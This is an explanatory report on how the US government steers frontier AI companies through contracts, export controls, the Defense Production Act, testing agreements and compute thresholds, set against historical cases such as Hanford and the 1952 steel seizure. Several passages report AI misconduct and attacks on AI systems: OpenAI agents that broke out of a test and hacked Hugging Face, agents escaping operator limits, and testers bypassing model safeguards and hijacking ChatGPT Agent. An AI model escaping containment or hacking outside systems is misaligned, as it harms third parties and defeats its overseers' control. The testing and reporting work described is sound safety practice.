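# Partnership between governments and frontier AI companies: incentives, pressure and the power to decide

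## What close partnership means and which decisions are at stake

Governments can gain a say over advanced artificial intelligence without building it themselves. They buy it, test it, set security rules for it, and sometimes reward or threaten the companies that make it. These frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company and a government can work together for years before a disagreement raises the question of which one makes the final decision.

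In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. A federal judge in California struck down that designation on 27 August (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*), but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different rule (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

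### Terms

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but copying the finished weights is little harder than copying any other very large file, and whoever copies them has the model. Governments therefore care where a company keeps its weights and who can access them, whatever their views on who should own the company.

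In arguments about superintelligence and the state, the word means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. In the United States it has also had a much looser official sense since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces, applies the new name to the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. A program that forecasts sales would qualify.

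A close partnership is a lasting arrangement in which companies stay private but government shares in important decisions about their most advanced AI. Government shares in a decision when its objection can change the outcome, so an agency that receives test results but cannot act on them does not share in the decision. Soft nationalization, a related term from Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024), is government control that grows through many separate policy tools without full ownership. In full nationalization, the state takes ownership of a company or an industry.

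### The range of state involvement

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that nationalization is only the most extreme of a government's options. There are five less extreme roles, and a government may play several of them at once.

The government's most ordinary role is as a customer. On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also launched America.gov, a portal where people ask about government services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A customer has power because it can spend its money elsewhere. The seller can also refuse the business, unless someone invokes a law that takes away that freedom.

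A government acting as a tester examines what a model can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered about half the questions accurately, and usually went on answering even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. The questions are kept secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Such a test gives officials valuable information but no power to hold a model back.

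A government can also set security conditions. In October 2026 CAISI and two security agencies issued ten practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, get past the limits set by their operators. The practices include confirming that an agent has been contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary. A government can enforce such advice by writing it into a contract, because a supplier that ignores it then loses the sale.

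Whoever controls releases decides whether a model goes out, when, and to whom. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to avoid the complications of blocking only some users. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI with a clause stating that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Lutnick relied on export-control law instead, so his directive did not formally contradict the order, but this made little practical difference to Anthropic's customers.

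In a joint project, a single programme run with or by government does most or all frontier AI development. A clear example from another technology is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army directed private contractors and university scientists to build the atomic bomb. The United States had no such programme for frontier AI in December 2026.

The last role is owner. In 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10%. It held no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but when *TIME* asked Trump whether it might take one, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further and proposes splitting the companies in two, with research run like the national laboratories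 and computing run as a public utility.

A state does not necessarily take on these roles in a fixed order. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will first seek visibility into what the companies are doing, then require its permission for certain deployments, then draw the companies into classified work, and will consider outright nationalization only if all that fails or a crisis intervenes. This forecast may prove right, but the sequence is too neat to describe 2026, when Lutnick's order to Anthropic arrived while the arrangements for voluntary testing were still being planned.

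### Ownership and control

A government can own a large stake in a company without gaining much control over it. The government became one of Intel's largest shareholders but, according to CoinGape, received no seat on the board. With a tenth of the shares and no director, it can vote at the annual meeting and sell its shares, but it does not choose which chips Intel designs.

US Steel is the reverse case. The company belongs to Nippon Steel of Japan, but the US government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions regardless of how much of the company the share represents. Anthropic is an even clearer case. In June 2026 the government owned none of the company but still decided, by letter, who could use its best models.

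Replying to a reader of *Soft Nationalization*, one co-author argued that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control, chiefly over uses that affect national security. If officials can get that control by other means, it is hard to see what buying the company would add.

This argument is sound, but it can mislead in two ways. First, full ownership does matter, because whoever owns all the voting shares appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Second, even a passive stake may change how the state treats other companies. A state that holds shares in one AI company has a new motive to favour it when testing, buying from or restricting its rivals. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets,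 compares the government to a referee who has acquired an interest in some of the teams. Asked in September 2026 whether the government should buy into the AI companies, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he hoped not and that it should not "get in the middle", according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

The Intel deal also shows that a government can have control over a company before it owns any of it. Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign when the government held no shares. Days later, he announced that the executive had agreed to give the government a stake.

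### The five decisions

A government may dominate one of five separate decisions about a frontier model and have no part in the other four, so the word "control" is too broad for tracing who prevailed in a particular case.

The earliest decision is what to build, including how large a model to train, which abilities to aim for and how much effort to put into safety. A government can influence this by paying for a particular product, such as a model for classified work, but a company that earns most of its money elsewhere can treat the request as one among many.

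The decision about how securely to keep the model covers protecting the weights from thieves, including foreign intelligence services, and vetting staff who can access them. Strong security costs companies money and slows their researchers, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Governments therefore have reason to want more security than companies would choose.

In June, Lutnick decided who could have the model. Anthropic had already made a similar decision itself when it withheld Mythos from the general public and gave it to a selected group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the central premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. This overstates the concession, because someone can believe that access to a model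 should be controlled without believing that the state must control it. Still, once both sides accept that access should be narrow, all they have left to argue about is who controls it.

Permitted use is a separate decision from access, because a customer with undisputed access can still use the model for a disputed purpose. Companies can write limits on use into the contract, or they can train the model to refuse certain tasks, in which case the restriction moves with the weights. A military customer may find trained refusals harder to accept because it cannot read them in a document beforehand.

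The remaining decision is whether to postpone a release, interrupt training, or give up a line of development. In 2026 it was often the companies that asked for delay and the government that resisted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace and more government oversight, and the Trump administration rejected a broad slowdown.

These decisions can overlap. A ban on foreign users restricts access and also delays the release for as long as it lasts. The decisions can also involve parties other than the government and the AI company. During the Fable 5 episode, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a way round the model's safeguards, and The Cairo Review suggests that the large cloud providers, whose data centres run the models, may become regulators of a sort.

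### Incentives, pressure and informal influence

Governments can get a company to agree in different ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the company refuses.

A company that turns down an incentive forgoes the benefit but is otherwise no worse off. The Pentagon contract at the centre of the Anthropic dispute was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Less visible benefits may matter more. Frontier AI companies want chips, electricity, building permits and help in foreign markets, and officials affect the supply of all of them. RUSI adds that being a trusted partner of the US government may itself be worth money, since giving officials early access can help a company win contracts and keep competitors out.

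Government pressure makes it costly for a company to refuse. A supply-chain risk designation can shut a company out of federal contracts and deter contractors from buying from it. Days before he imposed one on Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed compelling the company to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first, finance production and collect information from industry.

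The difference between the two depends on what a company could fairly expect beforehand. A firm that gets half its business from federal work experiences losing a contract as punishment, whatever the official who cancels it intends. Under US District Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes but may not impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticising it, which is a sensible legal boundary.

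Informal influence works through expectations that no rule states. The June executive order offered companies a voluntary arrangement for pre-release access, in which government tests or uses a model before the public or other customers get it. The trade publication TechTarget warned that participation, though voluntary on paper, might be an unofficial requirement for firms with federal contracts. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and continuous consultation around major launches. This evidence is thin and will probably stay thin, because an expectation that everyone meets produces no refusals, penalties or lawsuits for outsiders to examine. Secrecy limits the evidence further. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it the following month, according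 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Who is who in the US government

The White House (the president and the offices around him) sets policy by executive order and settles disputes between departments. In October 2026 Trump added a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, and they report to the president and his chief of staff. Trump formed it after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety pledge, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the pledge.

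The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces and can designate a supplier as a risk. Of all customers, it has the strongest reason to want no limits on how the AI is used.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA's director the job of determining which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose skill at cyber operations passes a classified threshold. Their developers may offer the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Press reports in June suggested that the NSA was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which would make it both a judge and a user of the most capable models.

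The Commerce Department promotes American business and administers export controls, the rules on what may go to foreigners. Export controls were the legal basis for Lutnick's letter. The department also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a long-established measurement and standards body, which CAISI is part of.

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The renaming order changed its full name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The June order does not mention it by name. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently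 asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury its findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the tiny office money and attention.

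## How governments steered private makers of strategic technology, 1942 to 2021

The US government bargained with private makers of strategic technology long before AI. Between the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic, it had companies run government-owned plants, ordered firms to put its contracts first, seized steel mills, promoted an encryption chip it had designed, and bought vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Even in wartime, companies kept more say than one might expect.

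### DuPont at Hanford

In autumn 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted DuPont to make plutonium by the pound. DuPont was a chemical firm that had spent decades building its own explosives plants. After a week with the scientists in Chicago, its engineers thought the odds of regular production in 1945 were poor even on favourable assumptions, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, in which the government and DuPont set out the scope of the work, DuPont pointed to its complete inexperience and suggested comparing plutonium with the alternatives. The government made the comparison, asked again, and insisted when DuPont was still reluctant. DuPont signed on 21 December 1942.

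The government paid DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. DuPont had refused any profit because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War. The government received all patent rights, owned the plants and promised to cover any losses or liabilities.

In exchange DuPont demanded complete control of the work, which Groves gladly gave because it spared him from settling disputes between professors and industrial engineers. DuPont recommended the processes and equipment, the University of Chicago agreed, and the government accepted them. The memorandum warned that by-products of the reaction might "poison" a reactor and stop it. This happened to the first reactor in September 1944, and it recovered only because DuPont had built it with 2,004 tubes for uranium instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design.

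DuPont had much less say over secrecy. The contract left out the product, the site and the process, and a separate top-secret letter defined them, according to Hagley's archive catalogue, *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*.

DuPont also kept the right to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement and set 31 October 1946 as its last day. The secretary of war pleaded with the company's president to stay, but he declined. The government still had the reactors, the plutonium and the patents, and General Electric took over the site. When officials came back in 1950 to ask for new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, DuPont requested full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that the work was important to national security. It ran that plant until 1989 for a fee of a dollar a year.

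### Laboratories that the government owns and companies run

In 1946 Congress made the wartime arrangement permanent by creating the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that owned the laboratories and factories and hired universities and companies to run them. In a 1951 report, which the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) reprints in part, the commission compared its contractors to the branch offices of an industrial company. It set their objectives, controlled security, safety and spending, and had full access to information about their work. The contractors managed the work, and the commission expected them to use their own initiative. Such contractors have designed and produced every nuclear warhead in the US arsenal.

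The agreement over Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, shows how much such a contract could leave out. The University of California wanted to stop running Sandia because its regents thought a university should not be involved in weapons production in peacetime. On 13 May 1949 President Truman wrote to Leroy Wilson, the president of the telephone company AT&T, that he had an opportunity "to render an exceptional service in the national interest" by taking over the laboratory. Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to break up AT&T, seeking to separate the units whose combination made the company attractive for Sandia.

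Wilson offered to run the laboratory for no profit and no fee, but he did not want the contract to hurt AT&T in court. David Lilienthal, the head of the commission, took the matter to Truman. According to Wilson's memo, reproduced in Furman (1988), *Contracting in the National Interest*, Lilienthal later hinted to him that the Justice Department had no plan to press the case against AT&T.

Furman, who wrote her history for Sandia while AT&T still ran the lab, argues that the company acted mainly from a tradition of public service. The memo she prints makes that hard to accept in full. Yet if Wilson believed the Sandia contract would protect AT&T, he got little for certain. The Justice Department refused to postpone the suit, though the case stalled until 1951. A settlement in 1956 put AT&T under strict regulation but let it keep its manufacturing arm, and by then the Defense Department had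 become its ally. These events don't show how much the contract helped.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and modelled it on the emergency laws of the Second World War. Three of its seven parts, called titles, remain. Title II, which let the president requisition property, lapsed in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit.

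Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders. In practice, an agency puts a priority rating and a delivery date on the contract. The president can also allocate scarce materials.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend, guarantee loans, make grants, buy goods or promise to buy them, and install its own equipment in private factories, so that companies expand production they would otherwise consider too risky. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, adds that Canadian, British and Australian firms can qualify as well as American ones.

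Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains miscellaneous provisions, two of which matter for AI. One lets the government demand information from businesses, and officials have traditionally used it to survey whether an industry could meet defence needs. The other lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government and one another, with some protection from antitrust law, under which rivals can normally be punished for planning together. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump invoked this second provision in June 2026 so that weapons makers could work together on munitions shortages. Title VII also lets the government block foreign takeovers on security grounds.

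Congress has widened the Defense Production Act's definition of "defense" to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Before 2023, presidents had used the Act to expand missile production, respond to Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, speed up deliveries of baby formula and invest in clean energy. Most of these uses prioritized orders for physical goods or paid for more of them. No well-known use before 2023 required a company to report on the training of an AI model, as the Biden administration did that year, or to supply software without the limits its maker had set, as Hegseth threatened to require of Anthropic in 2026.

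Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. It lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again for several weeks in autumn 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the latest renewal ran to 30 September 2026, and a bill proposed extending it for five more years.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

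The seizure changed the companies' management very little. Sawyer told their presidents to carry on as operating managers for the United States, and the firms could go on collecting revenue and paying dividends. The government took the power to set the terms of employment, and with it the decision on whether production would stop.

The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June 1952, the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle strikes. Black also held that the president's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production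 going. His opinion still allowed the government to take the mills if Congress authorised it.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed and added the test that lawyers still use. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain in a "zone of twilight" where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had provided other ways to seize property and he had used none of them. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the president to take over a plant that failed to fill a compulsory defence order, but Truman had placed no such orders. A title of the Defense Production Act that later lapsed allowed the government to acquire property through a formal legal process, which the administration had called "much too cumbersome".

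The government's best precedent was Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941, which Jackson had defended as attorney general. He now said that case was different because the aircraft company was under direct contract to supply the government, its plant contained government-owned machinery, and its owners had all but consented. Signing defence contracts and housing government equipment therefore make a company easier to seize.

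After the ruling the steelworkers struck for 53 days, which left the country without a large part of its steel in the middle of a war. The court had not considered whether Truman was right about the danger. Its decision gave officials who want to direct a private company a strong reason to find a statute first, as Lutnick did when he relied on export-control law in June 2026.

### The Clipper chip

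In the early 1990s the government tried to influence encryption technology through persuasion and purchasing power alone. AT&T was preparing a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls, and law-enforcement and intelligence officials feared losing the ability to listen in. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed.

The chip encrypted calls well enough to stop an ordinary eavesdropper. Each chip also had its own secret key, which the government split in two, depositing half with each of two federal agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key. Police with legal authority to tap the line could get both halves of the secret key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

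The US government encouraged companies to use the Clipper encryption chip without requiring it by law. It adopted the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994, bought several thousand AT&T devices containing the chip, and offered easier export of Clipper products at a time when US law treated strong encryption as a munition. AT&T went along, but hardly any other company did. Software and hardware firms objected that foreign customers would not buy a product to which the US government held the keys, and civil-liberties groups objected to the government holding keys at all.

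In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow. The receiving chip checked the extra block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try fake blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour, and then talk with strong encryption that the police could not unlock. People around the world were already sharing free encryption programs that contained no escrow. By 1996 the Clipper chip was defunct, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules it had used as an inducement.

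### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defence departments to produce 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. The government left the research to companies and placed large orders with several of them at once, so that they could build factories and make doses while the trials were still under way.

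The terms varied with how much each company needed. Moderna, a small firm with no product on the market, received about $955 million for development and another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money. In July it signed a contract to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only once regulators had authorised the vaccine and the company had delivered it. Sanofi and GSK could receive up to $2.1 billion for their joint vaccine, which the United States never authorised. The government also put Defense Production Act priority ratings on vaccine contracts, which moved the manufacturers ahead of other buyers for scarce supplies.

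Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, unusually fast for vaccines. Deliveries reached about 64 million doses by the end of January, far below the target.

The hardest disagreement was over timing. Trump wanted a vaccine before the November election. In September nine drug companies publicly pledged not to seek authorisation until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. In October the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, asked for about two months of safety data despite White House objections. The companies and the regulator were therefore both holding out for more time. If the regulator had taken orders from the officials buying the doses, the companies would have had to resist the pressure alone.

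### Who decided

| Decision | Hanford, 1942–46 | Steel, 1952 | Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Warp Speed, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Government chose the product, DuPont proposed the design | Companies | NSA designed the chip, most manufacturers ignored it | Companies designed vaccines, government chose which to fund |
| How securely to keep it | Army | Not in dispute | Government held the keys | Mainly companies |
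| Who may have it | Government | Companies, within wartime allocation rules | Government controlled exports, buyers chose other products | Government allocated the doses it bought, companies sold others abroad |
| What it may be used for | Government | Customers | Users | Regulator |
| Whether to delay or stop | Government for the project, DuPont for its own part in it | Truman tried to prevent a stoppage, the court overruled him | Manufacturers and buyers, by staying away | Companies and regulator |

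The government had the most control at Hanford, where it paid for everything and owned the result. Since 2024 people have called for an AI Manhattan Project. The two situations are alike in one respect, because in 1942, as now, the government lacked the necessary skills and had to find them in companies and universities. But the financing was very different. DuPont built Hanford with public money and had no other buyer for the plutonium, while frontier AI companies built their models largely with private capital and sold them to the public before the Pentagon began to argue about terms. If one of these companies stopped working with the government, as DuPont did at Hanford in 1946, it would keep its model.

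The steel mills are closer to AI companies in ownership, and the government lost that case because no statute authorized it to seize them. Congress could pass such a statute, so private ownership protects an AI company less than the ruling suggests.

AI companies also sell across the world, as the vaccine makers did. Warp Speed dealt with this by buying priority for American orders, which works for doses because a dose that goes to Ohio cannot also go to France. An AI model can serve both, within the limits of the available computing power. A priority order would therefore be useful for obtaining chips or computing time, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over what a customer may do with a model it can already get. Foreign customers also raise the problem that sank Clipper, because some will buy elsewhere if they come to think that the US government has secret influence over an American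 model.

The biggest difference is that software can be copied. The army could fence off Hanford and own everything inside. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, a government is in roughly the position the US government was in during the 1990s, when it could regulate American companies but could not recall free encryption software. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control, because the developer, or an official who can give the developer orders, can still cut off a customer.

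## Voluntary promises, reporting duties and security levels, from 2023

In early 2023 no US agency had the job of checking what a frontier AI company was training or how it protected the trained model. The Biden administration asked the companies for voluntary promises, and within months it ordered the largest developers to report on their work. In 2024 two companies also agreed to let government scientists test models before release.

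### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight public commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments, and to guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff. The other five promises were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what each model could and could not do, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and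 cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version compared each new model with the same company's best existing one, so the promises applied in practice to smaller developers too. Neither version included penalties or a way to check compliance. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

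Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%.

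The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic had documented a programme for detecting insider threats.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Some of the eleven companies also train few models of their own. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how easily a thief could take the weights. It is better evidence of a flaw in the arrangement, since only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything and the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance.

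The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of their score reflects what they would have done anyway.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which created legal duties on some of these subjects. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

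The order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

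Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Running at 40% of that speed, 30,000 of them would take about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so the reporting duty would mainly affect the next generation of models.

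The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the system permanent, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule never took effect. President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

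Critics had argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to find out whether factories could supply the armed forces, and that requiring companies to keep reporting on commercial research stretched the Act too far. The argument has some merit, but the Act gives the government broad power to collect information, and the weights of a powerful model plausibly matter to defence. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

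The reporting duty gave officials no power to stop a training run, demand better security or delay a release, so all five decisions stayed with the company. The government could still gain time, because an official who learns of a planned training run can seek a new law, offer help or apply pressure before the model exists.

### What the threshold would have caught in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

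If Biden's order had stayed in force with the same reporting threshold, Anthropic would probably still have had to report something, because a few of its models may have exceeded the threshold and the order also covered plans to train models above it. Anthropic would also have had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. From these reports, officials would have known where Anthropic's computers were and roughly what it planned to train next. But the threshold would not have entitled them to safety-test results for most of the models Anthropic released, including some of the best.

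A fixed computing threshold also becomes looser as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2023 takes 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A threshold of 10^26 would then no longer cover it, even though it is just as dangerous.

California also used the 10^26 FLOPs figure in SB 53, an AI safety law it passed in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, blamed reliance on the 10^26 figure, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic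 had supported SB 53 with that figure as a starting point, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations a few days before Anthropic's disclosure. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, and warns that compliance costs could hurt smaller developers and help rich ones. If all leading models were that large, the threshold would be far below the frontier, but Anthropic's figures put at least some frontier models less than ten times above it. Sacks may still be right about other companies' models,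 but those companies usually keep their training totals secret, so a regulator choosing a threshold needs the kind of reports that the Biden order would have supplied.

A rule can instead be based on what a model can do, as in the 2026 federal review framework, which uses a classified measure of hacking skill. Someone then has to test the model, and the government needs the company's consent or a law to get access to it.

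### Testing agreements

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. All signatories of the White House commitments had promised to share non-public information with the government, and Wang and colleagues counted these agreements as the only documented cases of signatories doing so.

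The institute and its British counterpart first tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its skill in biology, hacking and software development, and for how well its safeguards worked. In most cases the American testers got past the safeguards with methods that were already public. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and the institutes published their findings in November. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. The agreements let the institutes advise the companies, but the companies still chose the release date.

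In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept the voluntary testing. CAISI was to concentrate on risks that officials could classify as national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to examine foreign models and resist burdensome regulation of American companies by foreign governments.

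CAISI continued to work with companies much as before. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Its staff combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and took control in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It had an obvious commercial reason to do so, but the arrangement would come under far more strain if a finding meant a three-month delay.

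Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in 2026, which brought the number of companies to five.

### RAND's security levels

Testing a model's abilities does not prevent its theft. The standard reference on model theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the US government on defence.

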